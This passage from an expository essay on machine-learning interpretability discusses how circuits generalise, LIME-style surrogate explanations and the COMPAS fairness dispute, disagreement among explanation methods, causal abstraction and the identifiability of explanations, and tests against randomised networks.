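Rai and colleagues made several versions of four simple tasks, found a circuit for each version, and tested it on the others. In 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, each version's circuit worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Some of the other failures may be much smaller, because the researchers counted any loss larger than their measurement noise as a failure.

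They also found that a single circuit can combine two mechanisms without losing faithfulness. When they mixed addition problems with the box questions, they got one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. A researcher who treated the mixture as one task could easily conclude that the network used a single method.

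Two circuits can have different connections and still do the same thing, so comparing them by how many connections they share can be misleading, though it is easier than testing them on new inputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports very little overlap between circuits for differently worded versions of the same task, and concludes that the network uses different circuits for them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but they worked on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of their performance.

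Bayat Makou and colleagues even got different circuits when they repeated the same search on the same kind of words. The result for copying agrees with Rai and colleagues, whose circuits for copying sequences worked in both directions in all nine pairs. Low overlap between circuits for differently worded prompts is therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms unless the circuits also fail on each other's prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* describes one such failure, in which a circuit meant to make the network prefer plural verbs made it prefer singular ones on another sentence.

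A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends on how researchers test it. Many keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including connections that their search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Some circuits do work well on new inputs. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes one that makes verbs agree with their subjects. Interventions on this circuit moved the network's preference between singular and plural 82% of the way to the target with new subjects, and 85% with new verbs. Activations from more complicated sentences also worked in the simplest type of sentence, but activations from the simplest type didn't work well in more complicated ones. A researcher who studied only the simplest sentences might therefore have found something that didn't generalise.

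Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to prevent such failures by searching for a circuit many times, each time on a random part of the data, and keeping only the components that nearly every search selects. They prove that, with high confidence, these choices stay the same after any

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

changes to the list of examples, where p is the chance of leaving out each example and τ is the share of searches that must agree. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. The guarantee covers five added, removed or replaced photographs of crocodiles, for example, but it doesn't say whether the circuit works on cartoons of crocodiles. Anani and colleagues had to test that kind of change separately, and found that their circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones on unfamiliar kinds of images.

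Sometimes a circuit fails on new inputs because the network itself has no general method. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) studied how a 2-billion-parameter language model adds numbers of one to eight digits. The importance of its connections depended on the lengths of the two numbers, and the 64 combinations of lengths fell into about five groups. Putting the longer number second instead of first sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%. Order doesn't affect a sum, so this is a fault in the network. A researcher who had studied only one group would have missed it.

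*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) uses circuits to predict such faults. It compares sums written in digits with sums written in words. A network almost always got a sum in words wrong when it didn't use its circuit for digits, and it could still fail when it did. Checking whether the network used the circuit predicted success at least as well as probes trained on thousands of examples, and it didn't require knowing the correct answers. An engineer could use this check to find problems the network will probably get wrong, but would still have to test the network on the rest.

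## Simple surrogates for opaque decision systems

A surrogate is a separate, simpler model that people fit to a network's outputs and then use to explain them. Unlike a circuit, which keeps some of the network's components, or a projection, which keeps some of its activations, a surrogate keeps neither. Building one doesn't require access to the network's internals, so people also use surrogates to explain systems that companies keep secret, including some that aren't neural networks. Banks, courts and hospitals use many such systems to make decisions about individuals, who may want to know the reasons.

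### A straight line around one case

The best-known method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain why a classifier put an email in a certain category, LIME makes thousands of copies of the email, removes a random selection of words from each, and records the classifier's output for every copy. It then fits a linear model g, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words that are present. The fit minimises

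Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))²

summed over the altered copies z, where f is the classifier. The factor π(z) makes copies that resemble the original email x count for more:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here D is a measure of distance and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence decreases with distance. LIME also limits how many words can have a weight, to six or ten in some of the experiments, so that a person can understand the result. For images, it greys out patches instead of removing words.

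The weighting is easier to follow with a single number as the input. Suppose a court uses a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and the score depends only on age. It is 10 at age 20, 4 at 30, and 3 at both 40 and 50. We can fit a straight line to these four points and give more weight to the ages near the person we care about. With σ = 10 years, the results are:

| Line fitted | Change in score per year of age |
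|---|---|
| Around a 20-year-old | −0.55 |
| Around a 30-year-old | −0.33 |
| Around a 50-year-old | −0.01 |
| To all four ages equally | −0.22 |

The first three lines are local surrogates, each meant only for people close to the age it was built for. For example, the 20-year-old's line predicts a score of −6.6 at age 50. The last line is a global surrogate, which has to describe the system over its whole range. Global surrogates can also be short lists of rules or small decision trees.

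A local explanation depends on what counts as local. If we increase σ to 30 years, the slope for the 20-year-old changes from −0.55 to −0.26, even though the score stays the same. LIME also draws its altered copies at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting LIME's surrogates involves several sources of uncertainty, which users should take into account.

A crude surrogate can still reveal a serious flaw. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified about 94% of held-out test posts correctly. But their surrogate method, LIME, gave a large weight to the word "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism category. On websites about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A second classifier, trained after the researchers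 had removed many such accidental clues, was less accurate on the posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the websites (69.0%). Crowd workers with no training in machine learning were good at picking the better classifier once they saw the explanations, even though the other one had the higher test score.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. There was no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from looking at the photographs a second time. The researchers could be sure that LIME was right because they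 knew about the snow in advance, but people normally use LIME on systems whose flaws they don't know.

### Right answer, wrong reason

Critics say that a surrogate's explanation is a rationalization, a respectable reason for a decision made on other grounds. Rudin (2018) makes this objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

She first argues that an explanation of this kind can't be completely faithful, because if it were, we could use it in place of the original system. A surrogate that agrees with the system 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and she concludes that we can't trust either the surrogate or the system. But anyone who can run both can check whether they agree on a particular case, which makes the problem less worrying than it sounds. A local surrogate may also be exact within a small region. If the court's score stays at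 3 between the ages of 40 and 50, a flat line describes it perfectly there.

Rudin's second, more serious point is that a surrogate can give the same answers as the system while using different information. Suppose a risk score depends on age and criminal history but not on race. Race is correlated with both in the datasets she has worked with, so a surrogate that uses race could be fairly accurate, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the system predicted a man's arrest because he is black. Comparing the surrogate's answers with the system's wouldn't reveal the mistake. Rudin would rather call such surrogates "summary statistics" or "trends" than explanations.

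She also complains that explanations leave out too much. One example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network relies on. For a photograph of a husky, the map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". A user who saw only the husky map might think that the network had recognised the dog for good reasons.

Rudin recommends using a system that people can understand in the first place. She gives a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score with well over a hundred inputs. Rudin says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed an opaque system. This is a good reason to avoid surrogates for tabular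 data about people, but many developers think neural networks are much more accurate at tasks such as recognising images. Rudin also accepts that surrogates can help find faults. One network for reading X-rays relied on the word "portable", which showed what equipment the hospital had used, and she says even an explanation model would have exposed this.

### The dispute over COMPAS

American courts use COMPAS in decisions about bail and parole. Experts designed it by hand; it isn't a neural network. Rudin thinks it would be easy enough to interpret if its owner, Northpointe, published the formula.

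In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias, based partly on a regression on records from Broward County. According to *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), ProPublica concluded from the regression that being African-American leads to a higher score even after allowing for criminal history and sex. ProPublica also included age but assumed that its effect was linear. Rudin and her colleagues argue that the conclusion doesn't follow if the true effect is curved.

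The age-only score shows why. Suppose that group A consists of a 20-year-old and a 40-year-old, and group B of a 30-year-old and a 50-year-old. The best linear fit is

score ≈ 11.5 − 0.2 × age + 1 (if in group A)

| Person | Actual score | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, age 20 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Group B, age 30 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Group A, age 40 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Group B, age 50 | 3 | 1.5 |

The surrogate gives group A an extra point, although the score ignores group. A straight line can't follow the steep drop after age 20, and the group term makes up for a little of the error. Even with a thousand people of each kind, the estimate would still be one point, and its standard error of only about 0.05 would make it look very precise.

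Someone who could run the scoring program would find the mistake quickly. She could enter the 20-year-old again as a member of group B, and the score would still be 10. If she switched the group for all four people and fitted the same linear model to the original and new results, eight in all, the estimated effect of group would be exactly zero. The line would still be wrong about age, but that error would no longer distort the estimate for group, because both groups would contain the same ages. LIME has this advantage over a regression on court records because it changes the inputs itself, but outsiders can't run COMPAS on inputs of their choice.

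Rudin and colleagues therefore looked for indirect evidence about age. Northpointe's documentation describes the score as a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest and several subscales, such as one for history of violence. If that is right, a plot of scores against age should have a straight lower edge, formed by people with no criminal history. The edge they found was curved. For the general score, it fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 up to 50, and by 0.021 after that. For the violence score, it fell about eight times as fast before age 22 as after 48. After subtracting this estimated effect of age, they found that COMPAS doesn't necessarily depend on race.

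This is reasonable evidence, but it also relies on assumptions, including that the data for most ages include someone with the lowest possible risk on every subscale. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse. If few people in their early twenties have the steady work and education that earn the lowest risk on the work and education subscale, the edge would be higher at those ages even if age itself had a linear effect. They say they can't verify their hypotheses without Northpointe's data. So neither ProPublica's regression nor Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction establishes whether COMPAS uses race.

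ProPublica's broader complaint also doesn't depend on the regression. In the example, the average score is 6.5 in group A and 3.5 in group B, even though the formula ignores group. Northpointe used a different definition of fairness and rejected all of ProPublica's claims of racial bias. Rudin and colleagues report that a model based only on age would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. A surrogate can't settle whether this is a problem with the definition or a sign that scores based on age really do burden one group more.

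### When the surrogate looks fair

The same curve can hide discrimination. Suppose the court's score now adds a point for everyone in group B, so that the four scores are 10, 5, 3 and 4 in order of age. The best linear fit is

score ≈ 12.5 − 0.2 × age + 0 (if in group A)

The surrogate shows no effect of group, because the real penalty for group B cancels the false one for group A. It is as accurate as the previous surrogate, so an auditor who looked only at faithfulness would have no reason to worry. She would find the penalty if she entered each person into the system twice, once in each group.

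People who want an unfair system to pass inspection can also deliberately produce an explanation that makes it look fair, which researchers call fairwashing. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) cites several studies in which popular explanation methods proved vulnerable to this. An explanation from the company that sells a system is therefore weak evidence that the system is fair, unless someone independent can test the system.

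### Surrogates as idealized models

The philosopher Will Fleisher defends surrogates against the rationalization objection in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher 2022). He states the objection as an argument with three premises: a surrogate doesn't compute the same function as the original system, it is imperfectly faithful to that system, and a model with both defects probably doesn't give much understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third because it would also rule out much good science. The ideal gas law has similar defects, yet students understand gases better after learning it. Elgin's case for felicitous falsehoods belongs to the same tradition.

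He finds three benefits of scientific idealizations in LIME as well. Its linear models are simple enough for people to follow, and they focus on the patterns that matter to the user. A loan applicant would rather know how a slightly higher income would affect the decision than what every connection in the network does. Biologists make a similar choice when they assume an infinite population to study why vampire bats share food.

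The third benefit, which Fleisher calls flagging, is harder to accept. A physicist who sees that the gas law sets the forces between molecules to zero learns that those forces hardly matter. Fleisher thinks that LIME's grey patches likewise tell the user which parts of an image don't matter. But physicists know from measurements and better equations when they can ignore the forces. LIME may grey out a patch only because it has reached its limit on the number of patches it can keep. If 12 patches matter equally and the limit is 10, two that matter will turn grey, and the user can't tell them from the grey patches that don't matter.

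Fleisher's own account of explanation helps here. He says that an explanation gives information about causal patterns, and that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. By this standard, the surrogate that gives group A an extra point is simply mistaken about group, since moving someone to the other group leaves the score at the same value. The flat line for people in their forties is also much simpler than the system, but it passes. Fleisher is therefore right that the third premise is false, and Rudin is right that a good fit isn't enough. Whether a surrogate is an acceptable idealization depends on what happens when someone changes the inputs. (The philosopher Emily Sullivan has proposed more detailed criteria.)

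One of his replies to sceptics seems too modest. He says we are in roughly the same position with surrogates as with scientific models in general, because we can understand bat evolution or climate change only through models. But the owner of a network can run it on a million altered inputs in an afternoon, while nobody can rerun the evolution of bats with one factor changed, so we should expect more evidence for claims about a network than for claims about bat evolution.

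Fleisher also sets a high standard for explanations owed to a person. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because of her income, her income must be what drove the decision. A surrogate that is right about most applicants may still be wrong about her. He admits that current methods may not often produce well-supported models, partly because their results seem to conflict, and claims only that there is no objection in principle.

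### Methods that disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They counted it as a disagreement if two methods picked different top features (inputs such as salary), ranked them differently, or gave them opposite signs. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan under one method and against refusing it under another.

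Krishna and colleagues developed ways to measure how much two explanations disagree. One measure, feature agreement, is the share of the k most important features that two explanations have in common, so two lists of five with three shared features score 0.6. Using six explanation methods, eight systems and four real datasets, they found that the explanations often disagreed. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

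Some of these disagreements may occur because the methods measure different things. In the first example, the local line at the 50-year-old's age has a slope of almost zero, so age seems not to matter to his score. But the average of the four scores is 5 and his is 3, so we could also say that his age lowers his score by two points. Both statements are true. LIME gives the first kind of answer, and SHAP, another popular method, gives something closer to the second. Nearly all the data scientists knew that the two methods' numbers weren't directly comparable, but they still expected both methods to rank the same features highest. Users can't tell whether the methods really conflict unless they specify whether they are asking about small changes in a feature or about comparisons with other people.

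*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead lets engineers control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about a network. This may be convenient, but it changes the network, just as ScheduleFree+ changes training to suit convex theory. If two methods agree about the new network, we learn nothing about the old one, and both methods could still be wrong.

### Understanding as successful use

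In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, the philosopher Andrés Páez is more hopeful about global surrogates than about local ones. Among other problems with local methods, he cites a study in which adding the same constant to all the input data caused several methods to give wrong explanations, though it didn't affect the system's performance. He also argues that a local explanation doesn't let anyone reason about what would happen in other cases. For example, the 20-year-old's line predicts −6.6 at age 50. To use it safely, we would have to know where it stops working, which requires some idea of the whole curve.

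Páez calls the simplest global surrogates "toy surrogate models" and denies that they are idealizations of the usual kinds. A Galilean idealizer expects to remove her distortions eventually, but a surrogate without distortions would be the original system. Surrogates don't fit the definition of minimal models well either, because minimal models are supposed to pick out the factors that make a difference, and several equally accurate surrogates may pick out different ones. Páez says that there is no known ground truth for choosing between them. This is too strong if someone can run the system, since she can change one input at a time and see which ones affect the output.

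Páez concludes that a toy surrogate's value depends on what people can do with it. In his view, someone understands a system if she can use it successfully and answer questions about what would happen if things were different. He therefore requires a toy surrogate to come reasonably close to the system's performance and to pass tests with real users. In a survey he cites, only 36 of 117 papers on one type of explanation included a user study.

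One of his examples is a decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from an opaque system for predicting the risk of type 2 diabetes. The tree was less accurate than the original, but people identified high-risk groups better with it than with a list of rules. His other two examples are a list of rules for predicting strokes and a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. By his account, researchers fitted both to past cases rather than to an opaque system. The checklist used only age and previous failures to appear in court, but it did as well as a complex method with 64 inputs. Rudin would say that a court should just use the checklist, and that seems right.

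Judging surrogates by successful use is a fairly strict standard in these cases, though it may sound lower than truth. The surrogate from the COMPAS example predicts that the 20-year-old's score would fall by a point if he belonged to group B. It wouldn't, so someone who relied on the surrogate would fail Páez's test. But the test has to include hypothetical questions like this, because the same person would do fairly well if the test only covered the scores of people like those in the records.

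### From the system to the world

Páez suggests that patients could use the diabetes tree to decide which habits to change. To do this, they need to know what affects the disease as well as what affects the prediction. He acknowledges that the tree doesn't supply this causal knowledge, though he thinks it can be a first step towards it.

Scientists often train a network to predict a phenomenon, explain the network, and treat the explanation as a discovery about the phenomenon. Oh and Jin (2026) examine this last step in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. They assume for the sake of argument that the network predicts well and that the explanation is faithful to it, so their argument applies even to surrogates that describe the network accurately. They point out that good predictions show only that the network's outputs match the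 outcomes, and that a faithful explanation shows only how the network produces those outputs. Neither shows that the phenomenon works in the same way, and improving both wouldn't change this.

Oh and Jin distinguish several kinds of understanding. Functional understanding means knowing what something does without knowing how. Methods that treat a network as a black box, such as LIME, are best suited to giving this understanding of the network. Objectual understanding means grasping how the parts of a subject are connected, even if only by probabilities. A faithful explanation of a reliable network can contribute to objectual understanding of the phenomenon the network models by suggesting a possible structure, but only if scientists also have outside evidence, such as an established theory or an experiment. Explanatory understanding, at least on strict definitions, requires the actual mechanism.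 They argue that prediction and faithful explanation can't provide explanatory understanding by themselves.

DeGrave and colleagues studied networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Explanations of the networks' outputs showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. The explanations were accurate, since swapping the markers between images changed the output much more than swapping random patches of the same size. But the markers have nothing to do with the disease. They predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

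Testing at new hospitals exposed the markers, but it might not expose every such clue. Suppose that in every hospital researchers can test, sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones. A network that uses posture will then predict as well as one that uses the lungs, however many X-rays the researchers collect. To tell the two networks apart, they need an X-ray of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. They could alter an image or look for a ward that positions everyone the same way. Either way, they have to know something about lungs or hospitals that isn't in the explanation.

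## Different explanations that fit the same network

Two networks may give the same diagnosis for every available patient even though one relies on the lungs and the other on posture. A similar problem arises with a single network, because several explanations of how it works can pass all of a researcher's tests.

A small example is the rule for the lamp with two switches, which is called exclusive-or (XOR): the output is 1 if exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1, and otherwise 0. We can compute it as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". These two tiny networks do it in those two ways:

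first network: ReLU(A + B) − 2·ReLU(A + B − 1)

second network: ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A)

Each ReLU term is a hidden neuron. In the first network, one neuron is active when A or B is 1, and the other is active only when both are 1. In the second, one neuron is active when only A is 1, and the other when only B is 1.

| A, B | Hidden neurons, first network | Hidden neurons, second network | Output of both |
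|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The networks give the same output on all four possible inputs, so comparing outputs can't tell them apart, but an intervention can. Suppose we run each network on A = 1, B = 0, but replace the first neuron's activation with its value for A = 0, B = 1. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. In the first network, that activation is 1 for both inputs, so the output stays at 1. In the second network, the activation falls from 1 to 0, and so does the output.

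Choosing which activations to swap was easy here because we knew what each neuron did. With a trained network, a researcher has to work out which activations to swap, what they stand for, and which algorithm the network uses.

### Causal abstraction

The usual standard for saying that a network carries out an algorithm is causal abstraction. It requires a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, such that intervening on the network has the same effect as the matching intervention on the algorithm. In practice, researchers try many interchange interventions and measure the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of them where the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

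If we read the first network's neurons as "A or B" and "both", and count any output above ½ as a 1, the accuracy is 100%. The other algorithm doesn't fit under any reading of these neurons, because their activations are the same for (1, 0) and (0, 1). So causal abstraction can rule out a wrong explanation, at least in a network with no spare neurons.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether such criteria leave only one explanation. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the data could, in principle, determine its value. By analogy, Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria. They trained small networks on XOR and other logical functions so that they could search for explanations almost exhaustively.

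Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They first tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for places in the network where it fitted under interchange interventions. They tested only two algorithms this way, but both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

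The first neuron in our first network has activations 0, 1, 1 and 2, which we can read in two ways. If we set the threshold between 0 and 1, the neuron computes OR, and if we set it between 1 and 2, it computes AND. In our network the AND reading fails at the next step, because both neurons would then compute AND and we couldn't tell (0, 0) from (1, 0). If a third neuron carried the missing information, both readings could work.

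The counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. If a circuit works, adding a neuron that hardly matters gives another working circuit. Méloux and colleagues also treat the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, although the network may contain two copies of it. The perfect scores for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss. The network may run both at once, but then neither is the whole explanation.

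When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy, and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit with one reading. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding more than four functions didn't noticeably reduce it further. This gives some hope that language models, which use each neuron for far more tasks, have fewer explanations, but nobody can search a language model exhaustively to check. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the last part of a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. But the layers they searched had at most three neurons each, so this is weak evidence about how a network's size affects the number of explanations.

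Researchers have also reached conflicting explanations in ordinary research. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues studied the same algorithmic task. Each group's explanation seemed valid, but the two proposed mechanisms were inconsistent. Wu and colleagues noticed the conflict and have worked on unifying the explanations. If they succeed, both explanations will turn out to be partial descriptions of one mechanism.

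### A map that can fit anything

A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers often transform a layer's activations h before they intervene:

z = φ(h)

Researchers replace some of the numbers in z with those from another input, undo the transformation φ, and run the rest of the network. Most use a linear φ, such as a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear.

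Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. They assume that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer and that suitable activations in any layer can produce any output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and the number of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text.

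The theorem holds because φ can act as a lookup table. If every input produces different activations, φ can match each set of activations to whatever value the algorithm would have computed for that input. After the swap, the reverse transformation can look up activations that make the network give the required answer. The map itself is then carrying out the algorithm. Pfleiderer warned that an economist who is free to choose any assumptions can reach almost any conclusion. Similarly, a researcher who is free to choose any map can fit almost any algorithm to the network.

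Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a language model reads that Anna and Ben went to a shop and that Ben gave a book to someone, and has to continue with "Anna". The proposed algorithm first checks whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned, then names the other one. With a flexible map, this algorithm perfectly fitted language models with random weights, even though those models couldn't do the task at all. With a linear map, it came close to a perfect fit only after the language models had been trained.

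Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have no principled way to choose how flexible a map should be. A linear map may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, but a flexible one may fit whatever the network does.

Their theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In another task, one of the three algorithms they tried stayed at about 50% accuracy even with a flexible map, apparently because the map wasn't powerful enough. But they measured accuracy on examples they hadn't used to train the maps, so the fit to random networks isn't just memorisation.

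### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 10,000 places has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 will appear to respond even if none do.

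*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for networks with random weights. Their saliency maps can still look sensible, and probes can still read properties from their activations. Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to untrained transformers and found apparently interpretable features.

The features found in trained networks may still be real, because text has plenty of structure before it enters a network, and random layers can pass much of it on. A feature that responds to French words may reflect a real property of the text even in a network that has learned nothing about French, so finding such a feature is not evidence of what the network learned.

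*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes testing an explanation against networks with the same architecture and random weights. A researcher applies her method to the trained network and to B randomised ones, and computes

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small comparison can reach the usual 5% threshold.

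One test used linear probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's activations. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT at any layer. When the probes identified parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the randomised copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the numbers that represent each word at the input. The high accuracy of linear probes on BERT is therefore a poor guide to how much BERT's layers contribute.

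The results for places were more encouraging. Probes predicted a place's latitude and longitude from the activations of a language model with 160 million parameters. Probes using only the input representation of the name explained about 45% of the variation. By the last layer, this fell to about 38% if the layers had random weights, while trained layers did clearly better. The network seems to have learned some geography beyond what is in its representations of individual words.

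The same test would reject the flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues. If the trained network and all 100 randomised ones score 100%, p is 101/101 = 1. The linear maps have a better chance of passing, because they fit well only after training. Randomised networks therefore help with the dilemma, because a researcher can reject any map flexible enough to fit them. But two rival explanations may both fit the trained network better than the randomised ones, and a researcher can't use the test to choose between them.

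### Two sufficient causes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why several explanations may fit the same network. The first is underspecification, in which the data fit many explanations, just as many curves can pass through a few points on a graph. This mainly affects methods that look for patterns in outputs or activations, such as surrogates, probes and sparse autoencoders. The main remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, for example by permitting only simple probes.

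The second is overdetermination, in which the network has several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. It mainly affects methods that intervene, and restricting the explanations doesn't cure it. Suppose a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons, and outputs 1 if either is active:

P = X, Q = X, output = P or Q

Suppose a network contains two parts, P and Q, and still gives the right output when a researcher switches off either one. Then P alone, Q alone, and both together are three circuits that each reproduce the output perfectly.

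More interventions distinguish the circuits. If X is 0 and we set P to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only Q predicts 0 because it leaves P out. Setting Q to 1 rules out the circuit with only P in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both neurons. In general, adding tests can reduce the number of explanations that fit every result perfectly, but never increase it.

It is harder to know which questions to add for a large network. McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed a seemingly important component of a language model, other components could compensate. They called this the hydra effect. Such a backup may be active only in some contexts, so researchers can't easily tell in advance which interventions would reveal it.

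### Success without a miracle

A realist can accept all this and still hold that a network works in one particular way. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, calls the ideal description of a network's learned workings its "ur-explanation" and argues that each network has only one. They call an explanation faithful if it predicts both the activations at each layer and the final output. Olah made a similar point about sorting programs.

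Ayonrinde and Jaburi use Putnam's argument twice. Networks predict new data so well that it would be a miracle if their internal representations didn't correspond at least roughly to things in the world, so there is something inside the network to explain. If a researcher's explanation then predicts the activations very well at every layer, and interventions confirm what the activations represent, they argue that it would be a second miracle if her explanation were far from the ur-explanation. One of their examples is Nanda and colleagues' explanation of a network that does modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2.

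The first step depends on what counts as new data. Networks that detected COVID-19 from the markers on X-rays also predicted well, until someone tried them at other hospitals. The second step works only if false explanations rarely succeed. If the 45,543 explanations of the XOR network really are incompatible, most of them must be false, yet all of them met the criteria, so a false explanation meeting them is not surprising.

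Ayonrinde and Jaburi could answer that the criteria were too weak. Méloux and colleagues only required each neuron's activations to fall into two groups, and they let a circuit leave out parts of the network. Far fewer explanations would predict the actual activations of every neuron. This is a fair reply, but few explanations of language models come close to that standard, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that many explanations do worse layer by layer than the one for modular arithmetic. As they point out, a complete record of the network's calculations would always meet the standard, but people would learn little from it.

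### Choosing among the survivors

Scientists also use other standards when several theories fit the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these standards explanatory virtues and regard them as signs that an explanation is true. They consider three of them most important for choosing between rivals: simplicity, success on data that nobody used to build the explanation, and being hard to vary. To define the last one, they score an explanation E by

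log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change improves this score. Suppose we measure both terms in bits, and someone adds an exception that improves the fit by 3 bits but makes the explanation 5 bits longer. The score falls by 2, so we should leave the exception out.

Requiring that no small change can improve an explanation is a good defence against explanations that people patch after every failed prediction. However, two quite different explanations can both meet this requirement.

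Simplicity also depends on how we measure it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish counting the things an explanation mentions, measuring the length of its description, and finding the shortest program that produces it, and note that these measures may rank explanations differently. Even if we only count logic gates, the ranking can depend on which gates we allow. If we build XOR from AND, OR and NOT gates, "A or B, but not both" takes four gates and "A without B, or B without A" takes five. If our only gates are OR and "without", the first takes four and the second takes three. A realist who uses simplicity to choose between these explanations needs a reason to think that one set of gates is closer to what is simple for a network.

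Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that we should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more node. In the example with P and Q, choosing the simplest circuit gives the wrong one, because the smallest circuits contain only P or only Q and the correct circuit contains both.

Realists may still be right that there is one true account of how a network works, and explanatory virtues may help researchers guess it. But a realist who claims to have found that account needs evidence that rules out its rivals, so realists have more reason than others to care about identifiability.

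### What an instrumentalist can accept

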